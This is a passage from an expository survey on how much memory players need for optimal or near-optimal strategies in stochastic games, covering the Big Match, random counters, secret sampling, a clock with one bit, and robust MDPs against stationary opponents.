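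This theorem requires the same memory structure to work in games of every size. Kozachinskiy (2021), in *One-to-Two-Player Lifting for Mildly Growing Memory*, lets the structure grow with the number n of positions in the game. The memory needed in two-player games grows at most in proportion to n if the memory needed in one-player games grows like the square root of n, and at most like n³ if it grows like n^(3/4). Lifting can fail once growth is linear. Kozachinskiy constructs a payoff rule for which 2n + 2 memory states are enough in one-player games, but some two-player game requires infinite memory.

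These theorems concern deterministic strategies. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, show that randomised strategies do not lift in the same way. In their main example there are two states, which we can call Low and High. Player 2 controls Low, where Player 1 loses a point at every stage. Player 1 controls High and gains a point there at every stage. The player in control decides whether to stay or move to the other state. Player 1 wins in either of two ways:

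- play eventually stays in Low for ever;
- play returns to Low infinitely often, and Player 1's running total does not fall to minus infinity.

Player 1 therefore cannot win by staying in High for ever.

Suppose first that chance replaces Player 2 and leaves Low with probability 1/100 at each stage. Player 1 then loses an average of 100 points per visit to Low. Player 1 can leave High with probability 1/200 at each stage and gain an average of 200 points per visit there. The total rises in the long run, and this stationary strategy wins with probability 1. Dantam and Mayr prove that under this winning rule, each player has an optimal stationary strategy in every one-player game, including those with chance moves.

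When both players have choices, Player 1 can still win with certainty by staying in High until the total is back to 0. But this requires counting without limit, since Player 2 may stay in Low for any length of time. If Player 1 uses a finite automaton, there is some number L such that each visit to High lasts at most L stages on average, unless the automaton gets stuck there and loses. Player 2 can leave Low with probability 1/(2L) at each stage, so Player 1 loses an average of 2L points per visit to Low. The total then falls to minus infinity, and Player 1's probability of winning is 0, even if the automaton has random updates and private memory.

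The one-player results hold because each player can respond to a known rate of leaving by leaving more slowly. In the two-player game, whoever commits to a rate first loses. Deterministic automata are also enough for each player alone here, but the fixed-structure theorem does not apply, because the number of memory states the automata need depends on the game.

Adding a second player sometimes increases the memory a strategy needs but keeps it finite. In another of Dantam and Mayr's games, Player 2 names an even number x up to 2n, and Player 1 loses x − 1 points. Player 1 then replies with an odd number y below 2n and gains y + 1 points. To win, Player 1 needs a positive long-run average, and the largest number that the players name infinitely often must be even. Player 1 can win with certainty by always replying with x − 1, for a net gain of one point per round. Lower replies lose points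 overall, and higher ones risk making the largest recurring number odd.

Player 1 needs n memory states to remember x. With fewer, even a randomised strategy cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning. In one-player games with this kind of objective, by contrast, a randomised stationary strategy can win with probability 1 wherever any strategy can. A deterministic strategy in these games may need a number of memory states exponential in the size of the game.

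## How much memory does near-optimal play need?

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy for the Big Match keeps an unbounded count of Lefts and Rights. Elon Kohlberg extended their result to all absorbing games in 1974, and Mertens and Neyman gave near-optimal strategies for every finite stochastic game in 1981. In all these strategies, the number of memory states grows in proportion to the number of stages played. Later strategies need far fewer states, and the number depends on whether Player 1 has a clock, whether the memory updates are random, and whether Player 2 can see the current memory state.

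### A discount rate that follows the payoffs

Mertens and Neyman's strategy keeps a number s, which starts at some large value M. At each stage, Player 1 converts s into a discount rate λ(s), which is lower when s is higher, and plays an optimal stationary strategy for that discount rate. After the stage, Player 1 adds to s the amount

payoff − v_λ(new state) + ε/2,

where v_λ(z) is the value of the λ-discounted game starting in state z. If the result is below M, Player 1 sets s back to M. Player 1 therefore plays more patiently after payoffs above the value of the new state and less patiently after payoffs well below it.

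In the Big Match, the open state is worth 1/2 at every discount rate. With ε = 0.18, s rises by 0.59 after each Right and falls by 0.41 after each Left while play is open. Player 1 plays Top with probability λ/(1 + λ), where the discount rate λ falls as s rises. Top therefore becomes less likely after a run of Rights and more likely after a run of Lefts, as in Blackwell and Ferguson's rule.

In their 2025 paper on public memory, Hansen and colleagues use the function λ(s) = 1/(s ln² s), where ln is the natural logarithm. Optimal play at rate λ ensures that λ × payoff + (1 − λ) × v_λ(new state) is on average at least v_λ(old state). The value of Player 1's position can therefore fall, on average, only when the payoff exceeds the value of the new state, and then by at most λ times the excess. But the same excess raises s, which lowers λ and so shrinks later losses. As s rises from M, the losses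 total at most the area under the curve λ(s) to the right of M, which is 1/ln M. So if M is large, the expected value of Player 1's position never drops far below its initial level.

The payoffs don't fall behind these values overall, because s records the running difference between them and never ends below its starting point. Shortfalls go unrecorded only when s is at its floor, M. The extra ε/2 limits the expected number of stages s spends there, so the effect of those stages on the average payoff vanishes as play continues.

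λ(s) has to fall quickly enough for the area under it to be finite, which rules out 1/s, but slowly enough that v_λ hardly changes when s moves a little. Hansen and colleagues show that 1/(s ln² s) meets both conditions in every finite game. Their proof uses a 1976 theorem of Bewley and Kohlberg that expresses v_λ for small λ as a series in fractional powers of λ.

If Player 2 plays Right n times in a row, s takes n + 1 different values, and Player 1 needs a separate memory state for each.

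### Why a deterministic counter cannot be much smaller

In the Big Match, a strategy with deterministic updating and no clock is worthless unless it has at least n memory states available for the first n stages. To see why, suppose that stage n + 1 adds no new state to those that could occur in the first n stages, over all possible play by Player 2. Then no later stage adds one either, because the update rule is the same at every stage and leads from these states only to each other. The strategy is therefore a finite automaton, which is worthless in this game. Any other strategy of this kind adds at least one new state at each stage, so it has at least n possible states by stage n.

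Hansen and colleagues, in *The Big Match in Small Space*, point out that this argument concerns the worst case. If the updates are random, a new memory state may become possible at every stage yet be so unlikely that it hardly matters. They mention that Player 1 can take advantage of this by keeping an approximate count or by counting only a random sample of the opponent's actions. They chose sampling, and the 2025 paper uses an approximate count.

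### A counter that moves at random

In 1978, Robert Morris described approximate counting, a computer science technique for counting many events in a small register. The register moves up only occasionally, with a probability that falls as the count grows, and each move stands for many events. The counter in the 2025 paper differs mainly in that it can also move down.

The counter s can take only the values M, γM, γ²M, γ³M and so on, where γ = 1 + ε/9. Let d be the amount that Mertens and Neyman would add to s, namely the payoff minus v_λ(new state) plus ε/2. Player 1 updates s as follows:

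- If d is positive, s moves up to γs with probability d/(s(γ − 1)) and otherwise stays the same.
- If d is negative and s is above M, s moves down to s/γ with probability |d|/(s(1 − 1/γ)) and otherwise stays the same.
- If d is negative and s equals M, s stays the same.

Above the floor, the expected change in s is exactly d. The counter therefore behaves on average like Mertens and Neyman's, but it rarely moves and covers a large range in few steps. Player 1 converts s into the discount rate 1/(s ln² s) and plays optimally for that rate. Neither the actions nor the updates depend on the stage number.

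In the Big Match, with ε = 0.18 again, γ = 1.02. If M = 1,000, the possible values of s are 1,000, 1,020, 1,040.4 and so on. When s is 1,020, a Right moves it up by 20.4 with probability 0.59/20.4, or about 2.9%, and a Left moves it down by 20 with probability 0.41/20, or about 2.1%.

Suppose Player 2 always chooses Right and play stays open. Then s rises by 0.59 per stage on average. The table shows how many memory states Player 1 will typically have used.

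| Rights so far | Average s | States used, random counter | States used, deterministic counter | Chance of Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,590 | about 25 | 1,001 | 1 in 86,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | about 100 | 10,001 | 1 in 540,000 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | about 210 | 100,001 | 1 in 7 million |
| 1,000,000 | 591,000 | about 320 | 1,000,001 | 1 in 104 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of stages eventually adds about 116 memory states, since 1.02¹¹⁶ is about 10. The counter could climb faster, but the probability that it moves up ten times in the first ten stages is less than one in 10¹⁵.

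Hansen and colleagues prove that in every finite stochastic game, whatever Player 2 does, Player 1 uses at most of order log n memory states in the first n stages, with probability close to 1. In the example, the counter has at most a one in 10¹² chance of climbing about 2,800 steps within a million stages. If Player 1 has a clock, Player 1 can guarantee the limit by never letting the counter pass it.

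At each stage Player 1 plays optimally for some discount rate. This gives the required guarantee even if Player 2 knows the rate and watches the counter throughout. Randomness reduces the memory needed here, and its result need not be secret.

The theorem describes how memory grows in very long games. For the Big Match with ε = 0.18, the proof requires M above 10¹⁹, and its guarantee starts only after about 10²⁶ stages. Blackwell and Ferguson's rule with M = 4 provably comes within 0.18 of the value from stage 25 onwards. The theorem's strategy may also do well long before its guarantee starts.

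### Why public memory has to keep growing

Memory is public if Player 2 can see the current memory state or work it out. All memory with deterministic updating is public, because Player 2 knows the rule and sees the same actions as Player 1. Player 1 can still draw each action at random in secret. If Player 2 could also foresee those draws, Player 1's strategy would in effect be deterministic.

In the Big Match, any Player 1 strategy with a fixed number of public memory states is worthless, even if it can also use a clock. *The Big Match in Small Space* proves this for deterministic memory updates, answering a question from Neyman, and the 2025 paper extends the result to random updates.

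Suppose Player 1 has k memory states. Player 2's plan can then be a grid that gives Left or Right for each stage and each memory state. Player 2 begins with a plan that has Right everywhere and revises it repeatedly:

1. Player 2 calculates Player 1's expected payoff at each stage under the current plan, and looks at late stages where it is at least some small number δ.
2. At each of these stages, there is a memory state that occurs with probability at least δ/(3k) while play is open, and for which the plan has Right. Player 2 changes that entry to Left.
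3. Player 1 can now win by playing Top at one of the changed entries. But these entries were all fairly likely to occur under the old plan, and the total probability of ever playing Top was at most 1. The chances of Top at these entries therefore have a finite sum, and Player 2 can make the total as small as desired by changing only entries after some late stage.

If a plan gives Player 1 at least δ at some late stage, the next plan has a new Left at that stage. Each stage has only k entries, so this can happen at most k times. In a long enough list, nearly all the plans therefore give Player 1 less than δ at that stage, and Player 2 draws one plan from the list at random. With ten memory states and δ = 0.01, drawing from a list of just over 1,100 plans keeps Player 1's expected payoff below 0.02 at every late stage.

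A strategy that depends only on a clock and a fixed number of the most recent stages is also worthless, because remembering those stages is a special case of finite memory with deterministic updating.

### Counting a secret sample

Player 1 can do better by keeping the memory state private. The first strategy of this kind, in *The Big Match in Small Space*, divides the game into epochs. Epoch i lasts about 2ⁱ stages and has i equal parts, and in each part Player 1 samples about i² stages at random. In epoch 20, for example, which lasts about a million stages, Player 1 samples about 400 of the roughly 52,000 stages in each part, or less than 1%.

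At every other stage Player 1 plays Bottom and ignores what Player 2 does. At the sampled stages, Player 1 follows a variant of Blackwell and Ferguson's rule. If m is the number of sampled Rights minus the number of sampled Lefts in the current part, Player 1 plays Top with probability

ξ⁴(1 − ξ)^(i + m), but never more than ξ⁴, where ξ = ε².

The count restarts from 0 in each part. The epoch number i in the exponent makes Player 1 more cautious with every epoch, so the total extra risk from the restarts is at most ξ.

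If Player 1's running average keeps falling clearly below 1/2, infinitely many of these parts must contain too many Lefts. Once i is large, a sample of i² stages detects this with probability at least 1/2. When it does, the count m falls to −i, where Player 1 plays Top with probability ξ⁴. Player 1 gets infinitely many such chances, so is certain to play Top eventually.

Player 1 has to remember the epoch, the part, the number of samples, the count m and whether to sample the next stage. With high probability, this takes at most 4i⁶ memory states up to epoch i. Since i is roughly log₂ n at stage n, the bound is roughly 4(log₂ n)⁶. This grows more slowly than n, but it falls below one state per stage only after a few billion stages.

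Player 1 has to keep the sample secret. If Player 2 knew which stages Player 1 was about to sample, Player 2 could choose Right at those stages and Left at all others. Player 1 would then see only Rights, almost never play Top, and receive 0 at more than 99% of the stages in epoch 20 and at an even larger share later.

The memory can grow as slowly as desired if we judge Player 1 by the limit superior of the running average, the highest level to which it keeps returning. Player 1 then uses much longer epochs, in which Player 2 can hide a long run of Lefts among enough Rights that the sample looks normal. The run lowers the average only temporarily.

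The method extends to all absorbing games. Kohlberg had shown how to reduce them to games that resemble the Big Match. In these games Player 1 has two actions, and one of them, Top, ends the game with a probability that depends on Player 2's action. Hansen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the reduction.

### A clock and one secret bit

In the long-run Big Match, neither a clock alone nor a finite automaton alone helps Player 1. Whether the two together could help was a long-standing open question until Hansen and colleagues showed, in "The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory", that a clock and two memory states are enough. For every ε > 0, Player 1 has a strategy of this kind that is ε-optimal both uniformly and under the limit-inferior payoff.

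This strategy also divides the game into epochs, but much shorter ones. We can call the two memory states Ready and Idle. Player 1 starts every epoch in Ready. In Idle, Player 1 plays Bottom for the rest of the epoch. In Ready, Player 1 may play Top, with a probability that depends on the position in the epoch. After each stage in Ready at which Player 1 plays Bottom:

- if Player 2 chose Left, the memory stays in Ready;
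- if Player 2 chose Right, it stays in Ready with probability (1 − ε)² and otherwise moves to Idle.

Equivalently, at the start of an epoch of s stages, Player 1 secretly draws a stage at which to consider playing Top. Stage j has probability ε(1 − ε)^(s − j), so later stages are more likely, and with probability (1 − ε)ˢ Player 1 draws no stage. Player 1 also samples each stage with probability 1 − (1 − ε)². The bit records whether Player 2 has played Left at every sampled stage so far in the epoch. When the drawn stage arrives, Player 1 plays Top only if this is true.

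Player 1 does not have to remember the chosen stage. With a clock, Player 1 can instead decide at each stage whether this is the one, using the probability that it is, given that no earlier stage was. For stage j this probability is

ε(1 − ε)^(s − j) / (1 − the total probability of the earlier stages).

The probability that Player 1 first plays Top at stage j of the epoch is then

ε(1 − ε)^(s − 1 + m),

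where m is the number of Rights minus the number of Lefts so far in the epoch. Player 1 never computes m, but sampling makes the chance of Top depend on it exactly. Each Right multiplies the chance by 1 − ε and each Left divides it by 1 − ε.

Most of the wins and losses in an epoch therefore balance. Suppose Player 2 chooses Left when the difference is m, which lowers it to m − 1, and later chooses Right, which raises it to m again. The chance that Player 1's first Top comes at the Left stage, and wins, is 1 − ε times the chance that it comes at the Right stage, and loses. After cancelling all such pairs, Hansen and colleagues obtain an exact formula. If W and L are the probabilities of winning and losing in an epoch that has D more Lefts than Rights, then

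W − (1 − ε)L = (1 − ε)^(s − D) − (1 − ε)ˢ.

For an epoch of 40 stages and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Player 2's actions in the epoch | W − 0.9L | What follows for Player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Lefts | 0.985 | Wins with probability 0.985 and cannot lose |
| 30 Lefts, 10 Rights | 0.107 | Wins are clearly more likely than losses |
| 20 Lefts, 20 Rights | 0 | Wins are 0.9 times as likely as losses |
| 40 Rights | −0.015 | Loses with probability 0.016 and cannot win |

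The epochs must be long enough to keep the total risk small, but short enough that Player 1 is not too slow to punish Left. Hansen and colleagues choose the length s of epoch i so that (1 − ε)ˢ is about 1/i^(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, epoch 100 has 48 stages and epoch 1,000,000 has 144. The risk from an epoch full of Rights is then about 1/i^1.1, which has a finite sum over all epochs. In an epoch where Lefts exceed Rights by at least a tenth of its length, Player 1's advantage is at least about 1/i^0.99, and these advantages have an infinite sum. Player 2 therefore cannot make such epochs a lasting share of the game while play stays open.

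To make the total risk less than ε, Player 1 has to play only Bottom during the early epochs. The total falls very slowly as this period gets longer, so with ε = 0.1, in the proof Player 1 plays Bottom for about the first 10²³ stages. As with the random counter, two memory states are enough in principle, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for a game of realistic length.

### Why the bit must be hidden

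If Player 2 could see the bit, they would choose Right in Ready and Left in Idle. Player 1 can play Top only in Ready, where it would meet Right and lose. With ε = 0.1, each Right moves Player 1 from Ready to Idle with probability 0.19, so Player 1 spends only about five stages per epoch in Ready. For the rest of the epoch, Player 1 receives 0 and cannot play Top to respond. Player 1's average payoff therefore tends to 0 as the epochs lengthen.

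Player 1 could also keep the bit secret by disguising it. Before play, Player 1 tosses a coin for every stage to decide whether to swap the names Ready and Idle at that stage. Player 2 can then see the name but learns nothing from it. Hansen and colleagues use this construction to show that every strategy with k private memory states is equivalent to a lottery over strategies with k public ones. In the Big Match, the lottery is near-optimal even though each strategy in it is worthless if Player 2 knows that Player 1 drew it. A lottery over finite automata without a clock cannot be near-optimal in this game.

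Someone who runs a strategy on a computer may prefer public memory, because an opponent gains nothing by reading it. The 2025 paper gives the example of a system with backups in several places. If the memory is private, each backup is another place where an opponent might read it. Backups of public memory don't carry this risk, and they make tampering harder, since the system can restore the state that most copies agree on.

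In some games, hiding Player 1's memory from Player 2 does not reduce the number of memory states needed. Dantam and Mayr construct games with 6k states in which Player 2 picks one of 2ᵏ combinations of choices and Player 1 has to copy it. Player 2's reply does not depend on Player 1's memory state, so Player 1 needs at least 2ᵏ memory states to win with probability 1, even with private memory and random updates. For k = 10, this is 1,024 memory states in a game with 60 states.

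### Recent stages, old stages and small probabilities

The bit is reset at the start of every epoch, so a player who remembers the play in the current epoch doesn't need it. Player 1 can calculate the correct probability of Top from the Lefts and Rights so far in the epoch. The length of the epochs grows like log n, so a clock and a memory of the last O(log n) stages are enough for near-optimal play in the Big Match.

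Y. Levy proved in 2012 that Player 1 also has near-optimal strategies in every finite stochastic game even if information about past play arrives with a growing delay. The delay at stage n can be of order n/(log n)^β for any β > 1. With β = 2, this is about 5,000 stages by stage 1,000,000. In the Big Match, Player 2 can hold Player 1 close to the lowest payoff if the delays are much longer.

The number of memory states doesn't measure how precisely Player 1 has to set the probabilities. The strategy with one bit needs smaller and smaller probabilities as the epochs lengthen. *The Big Match in Small Space* shows that every good strategy that has no clock and whose memory grows slowly enough also needs small probabilities. If it uses f(n) memory states by stage n, some of its probabilities must be below about 1/n^(1/(2f(n))). For three memory states and n = 10¹², this threshold is 1/100. Player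 1 can avoid small probabilities by using more memory, for example by tossing a fair coin ten times and counting the heads to produce an event of probability 1/1,024. A version of the sampling strategy uses at most one fair coin toss per stage, and its memory still grows only like a power of log n.

### The known bounds

The one-bit strategy has a counterpart for all absorbing games. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2021) prove in *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* that a clock and three memory states, which fit in two bits, are enough for near-optimal play. This holds whether the players have finitely many actions or a compact set of them, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.

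In the table, "enough" means that Player 1 has ε-optimal strategies of the given kind for every ε > 0.

| Games | Clock | Updating | Memory | States used by stage n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stochastic games | No | Deterministic | Public | Order n | Enough (Mertens and Neyman) |
| Big Match | No | Deterministic | Public | Fewer than n | Worthless |
| All stochastic games | No | Random | Public | Order log n, with high probability | Enough |
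| All stochastic games | Yes | Random | Public | Order log n, always | Enough |
| Big Match | Yes | Deterministic or random | Public | Any fixed number | Worthless |
| Absorbing games | No | Random | Private | A power of log n, with high probability | Enough |
| Big Match | No | Deterministic or random | Private or public | Any fixed number | Worthless |
| Big Match | Yes | Random | Private | 2 | Enough |
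| Absorbing games | Yes | Random | Private | 3 | Enough |
| All stochastic games | Yes | Random | Private | Any fixed number | Open in 2025 |

Computer scientists often measure memory in bits, and b bits can encode 2ᵇ states. A strategy with order n states needs order log n bits, while both the random counter and the sampling strategy need order log log n. In the earlier example of a million Rights, the deterministic counter takes 20 bits and the random one takes 9.

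The main open problem, shown in the last row of the table, is whether Player 1 has a near-optimal strategy with finite memory in every stochastic game. Hansen and colleagues did not know the answer in 2025, and no solution appears to have been published by November 2026. Their proof for the Big Match relies on the state changing at most once, so that the change can affect only one epoch, but in a general stochastic game play can move between states forever.

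It is also unknown whether order log n is the best possible for public memory. The number of states must grow without limit in the Big Match, but growth slower than log n might be enough. No one has shown that a public strategy with order log n states can be near-optimal both uniformly and by the limit inferior.

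## Against a stationary opponent, is a clock or a two-state automaton better?

A stationary opponent must use the same lottery over columns at every stage, so he cannot defeat a Markovian strategy by switching from Right to Left. Player 1 may face such an opponent when the uncertainty comes from an unknown but unchanging environment. Operations researchers model decisions based on limited data this way.

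### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a stochastic game with a single player, the decision maker, whose strategies are usually called policies. The state and the decision maker's action determine the odds of each possible next state. The decision maker often has to estimate these odds from past observations. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy can do well under the estimated odds but badly under slightly different ones.

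A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set, which contains all the odds that are plausible given the data. The decision maker looks for a policy that maximizes the worst-case payoff over this set. This is a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the odds from the set.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, each round leads to a good state, which pays 1, or a bad state, which pays 0, and then play returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Suppose the decision maker knows from data only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the decision maker always takes the same action, nature can choose p so that only 30% of rounds reach the good state. Choosing the action by a fair coin toss in every round raises this to 50%, whatever p is.

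The coin helps because a single number p sets the odds for both actions. If nature could choose the odds for each action separately, both actions might lead to the good state with probability 0.3, and the coin would be useless. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. It is s-rectangular if nature chooses separately for each state, though its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. An (s,a)-rectangular problem corresponds to a game of perfect information, in which nature moves after seeing the action, while an s-rectangular problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves, like the Big Match.

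Nature is weaker than an ordinary Player 2 because it chooses the odds once, before play begins. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls this the static version; in the dynamic version, the odds may change over time. The decision maker also has less information than an ordinary Player 1. The history in a robust MDP contains the past states and the decision maker's own actions but not nature's choices, so a policy is blind except for what the states reveal.

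Grand-Clément shows that, with discounting, these differences do not matter for the usual rectangular sets, because both sides have optimal stationary strategies in the corresponding game. They do matter for the long-run average. Mertens and Neyman's theorem allows both players to respond to the whole history, which nature cannot do in a robust MDP, so the theorem does not directly apply.

### A weaker test for Player 1

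Grand-Clément and Vieille therefore ask what Player 1 needs when Player 2 must play a stationary strategy. Let v_λ be the value of the λ-discounted game. A strategy of Player 1 is Blackwell ε-optimal against stationary opponents if there is some λ₀ > 0 such that it earns at least v_λ − ε for every discount rate λ below λ₀ and against every stationary strategy of Player 2.

Player 1 must choose a strategy first, without knowing λ. Player 2 may then choose a lottery over columns that depends on λ and on Player 1's strategy, but must use the same lottery at every stage. The target v_λ is the same as in the unrestricted game, because Player 2 has an optimal stationary strategy for each λ.

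In the Big Match, Player 1 can pass this test with a single coin toss. At stage 1, Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom with equal probability, and then plays Bottom at every later stage if play is still open. Suppose Player 2 chooses Left with probability q at every stage. If Player 1 starts with Top, the permanent payoff is 1 with probability q. If Player 1 starts with Bottom, each stage pays 1 with probability 1 − q. The expected payoff at every stage is

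q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2.

This strategy is Markovian and secures exactly 1/2 for every discount rate, which no stationary strategy can do.

The single coin toss is guaranteed to work only against a stationary opponent. If Player 2 plays Right at stage 1 and Left from then on, Player 1 receives 0 at every stage after the first, whichever way the coin falls.

Player 1 could also learn about a stationary opponent by playing Bottom for a thousand stages and watching which column Player 2 chooses. If Player 2 chose Left 90% of the time, Player 1 could then play Top and expect about 0.9. This strategy does better than the coin toss against many opponents, but it cannot guarantee more, because Player 2 can choose Left and Right with equal probability, which leaves nothing to exploit.

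### A column that makes Top harmless

Grand-Clément and Vieille add a third column, which we call Extra, to the Big Match. Extra pays 1/2 against either row, and play continues.

| | Left | Right | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1* | 0* | 1/2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The discounted value is still 1/2. Player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/2, for example by always choosing Extra. The usual discounted strategy still guarantees Player 1 this amount, but a single coin toss is no longer enough.

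Suppose Player 2 chooses Left and Extra with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/2, and Top then ends the game with probability 1/2, so Player 1 gets a permanent 1 with probability only 1/4. Otherwise Player 1 plays Bottom for ever, which pays 0 against Left and 1/2 against Extra, or 1/4 on average. The long-run payoff is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16.

Player 1 needs to try Top again if the first attempt does not end the game. The coin-until-Bottom automaton does this. Let z be the probability that one of its Tops ends the game against the same opponent. The automaton starts with Top half the time. That Top ends the game with probability 1/2, and otherwise the automaton returns to its starting state. So z = 1/2 × (1/2 + z/2), which gives z = 1/3. The long-run payoff is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

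The automaton earns 1/2 against every stationary opponent. Let l, r and e be the probabilities of Left, Right and Extra, and let w be the automaton's long-run payoff. Bottom for ever pays r + e/2 per stage on average. Top pays a permanent 1 with probability l and a permanent 0 with probability r. With probability e it meets Extra and the automaton starts again. Therefore

w = ½(r + e/2) + ½(l + e·w).

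Since l + r + e = 1, this simplifies to w(1 − e/2) = ½(1 − e/2), so w = 1/2.

In a discounted game, the stages before the automaton settles on Bottom also count. There is at most one such stage on average, and each has weight at most λ. The automaton's discounted payoff is therefore within λ of 1/2 against every stationary opponent. With λ = 0.01, for example, it guarantees at least 0.49.

### Why the number of Tops must be geometric

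A blind strategy must closely resemble this automaton to do well. As in a one-state game, a blind strategy here amounts to a lottery over fixed sequences of actions. Let N be the number of Tops in the sequence Player 1 draws, including any that would come after the game ends.

Against a stationary opponent, the long-run payoff depends only on N, because each Top has the same chance of ending the game no matter when Player 1 plays it, and any finite delay has a negligible effect on the average. If Player 2 chooses Extra with probability x, the game survives N Tops only if Player 2 chooses Extra against every one, which has probability xᴺ. We write G(x) for the average of xᴺ over Player 1's lottery.

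If Player 2 otherwise chooses Left, Player 1 gets 1 when the game ends and an average of x/2 when it stays open, so the payoff is

1 − (1 − x/2)G(x).

If Player 2 otherwise chooses Right, Player 1 gets 0 when the game ends and an average of 1 − x/2 when it stays open, so the payoff is

(1 − x/2)G(x).

These two payoffs always add up to 1. Player 1 can earn more than 1/2 against one of the opponents only by earning less than 1/2 against the other. To guarantee 1/2, Player 1 needs both payoffs to equal 1/2 for every x below 1, which requires

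G(x) = 1/(2 − x) = 1/2 + x/4 + x²/8 + x³/16 + …

By definition, G(x) is also P(N = 0) + P(N = 1)x + P(N = 2)x² + ⋯. The two series agree only if P(N = n) = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n ≥ 0. This is the geometric distribution with parameter 1/2, which the coin-until-Bottom automaton produces. If Player 1 accepts a small error ε, the distribution of N must still be close to the geometric one, and the permitted differences shrink to zero as ε does.

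This distribution comes from the discounted game, where Player 1 plays Top with probability λ/(1 + λ) at each stage and λ is the chance that play stops after each stage. If Player 2 always chooses Extra, the probability that Player 1 plays Top at least once before the game stops is exactly 1/2, and after each Top the probability of another is (1 − λ)/2. For small λ, the number of Tops is therefore nearly geometric with parameter 1/2. The discounted strategy spreads these Tops over about 1/λ stages, which requires Player 1 to know λ. A stationary opponent cannot exploit the timing of the Tops, so the automaton can play them all at the beginning.

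### Why no Markovian strategy works

A player with only a clock cannot produce the geometric distribution. A Markovian strategy chooses Top independently at each stage, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …, so the variance of its number of Tops is at most the mean, whereas the geometric distribution has mean 1 and variance 2.

To prove that this difference makes Player 1 worse off, we need to consider only two opponents. Let m = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … be the expected number of times Player 1 would play Top if the game never ended.

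The first opponent always plays Right. Player 1 then earns 1 per stage in the long run if Player 1 never plays Top, and 0 otherwise. The probability of never playing Top is the product of 1 − pₜ over all stages t. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), Player 1's expected long-run payoff per stage is at most e^(−m), which is 0 if m is infinite.

The second plays Left with probability q and Extra otherwise. The probability that some Top meets Left is at most the expected number of such meetings, qm. If this happens, Player 1 gets 1, and otherwise an average of (1 − q)/2. Player 1 therefore earns at most

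(1 − q)/2 + qm(1 + q)/2 = 1/2 − q(1 − m)/2 + q²m/2.

When m is less than 1, a small enough q makes this bound less than 1/2. With q = 1/5, the bound is 0.4 + 0.12m, so Player 1 earns at most about 0.486 against this opponent if m is at most 0.72. If m is greater than 0.72, Player 1 earns at most e^(−0.72), or about 0.487, against an opponent who always plays Right. Every Markovian strategy therefore falls short of the value by at least 0.013 against one of these two opponents. Since both opponents are fixed, the discounted payoffs approach these long-run payoffs as λ tends to 0. Therefore, no Markovian strategy is Blackwell ε-optimal against stationary opponents for ε below 0.013.

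Grand-Clément and Vieille prove the same result with a theorem of Lucien Le Cam. Under this theorem, the number of Tops approximately follows a Poisson distribution when Player 1 draws them independently with small probabilities. The Poisson distribution also gives the best Markovian guarantee. If c is the probability that Player 1 never plays Top, Player 1 earns c against Right. Because 1 − qp is at least (1 − p)^q, the game stays open with probability at least c^q against the opponent who mixes Left and Extra. With q = 0.36, this implies that no Markovian strategy can guarantee more than 0.479. Player 1 can guarantee about 0.478 by playing Top with probability 1/1,000 at each of the first 737 stages and Bottom afterwards.

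The table gives the long-run payoffs of four strategies.

| Strategy | Always Left | Always Right | Left or Extra, half each | Right or Extra, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, then Bottom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Top with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Top with probability 1/1,000 for 737 stages | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Coin-until-Bottom automaton | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

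The second strategy, which matches the automaton's chance of Top at each stage, does badly against Right. The third comes much closer, so in this game Player 1 gets only about 0.02 less with a clock than with the automaton.

Extra causes the difficulty because it lets Player 2 choose how likely a Top is to end the game. Suppose we remove Extra and let every Top end the game with probability 1/3, whatever Player 2 does. Player 1 then only needs the game to end with probability 1/2. A Markovian strategy can do this by playing Top at stage 1, Top with probability 3/4 at stage 2, and Bottom from then on. The game stays open with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. When Extra is available, Player 1 needs the right probability of ending the game for every x at once, which fixes the whole distribution of N.

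### Two memory states in product absorbing games

The automaton generalises to product absorbing games, in which each player has a set of actions we can call risky. Play ends with positive probability if both players choose a risky action, and otherwise continues. In the modified Big Match, Player 1's only risky action is Top, and Player 2's are Left and Right. In the original Big Match, both of Player 2's actions are risky.

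Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that in every such game, for every ε > 0, Player 1 has a Blackwell ε-optimal strategy against stationary opponents that an autonomous automaton with at most two memory states can implement. The construction starts from a formula for v, the limit of the discounted values v_λ as λ tends to 0. Rida Laraki published explicit formulas for absorbing games in 2010.

When λ is small, Player 1 can play nearly optimally by using a main lottery x and occasionally playing other actions. Let λαᵢ be the additional probability of action i, and let ᾱ be the sum of the αᵢ. In the Big Match, x always chooses Bottom, and the additional probability of Top is about λ, so Top's α and ᾱ are both 1.

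Suppose first that x contains no risky actions, so that only the occasional actions can end the game. For each column j, we need three quantities:

- g(j) is the average stage payoff when Player 1 uses x;
- A(j) is the sum over Player 1's actions of αᵢ times the probability that action i ends the game against j;
- B(j) is the same sum, with each term multiplied by the permanent payoff that follows.

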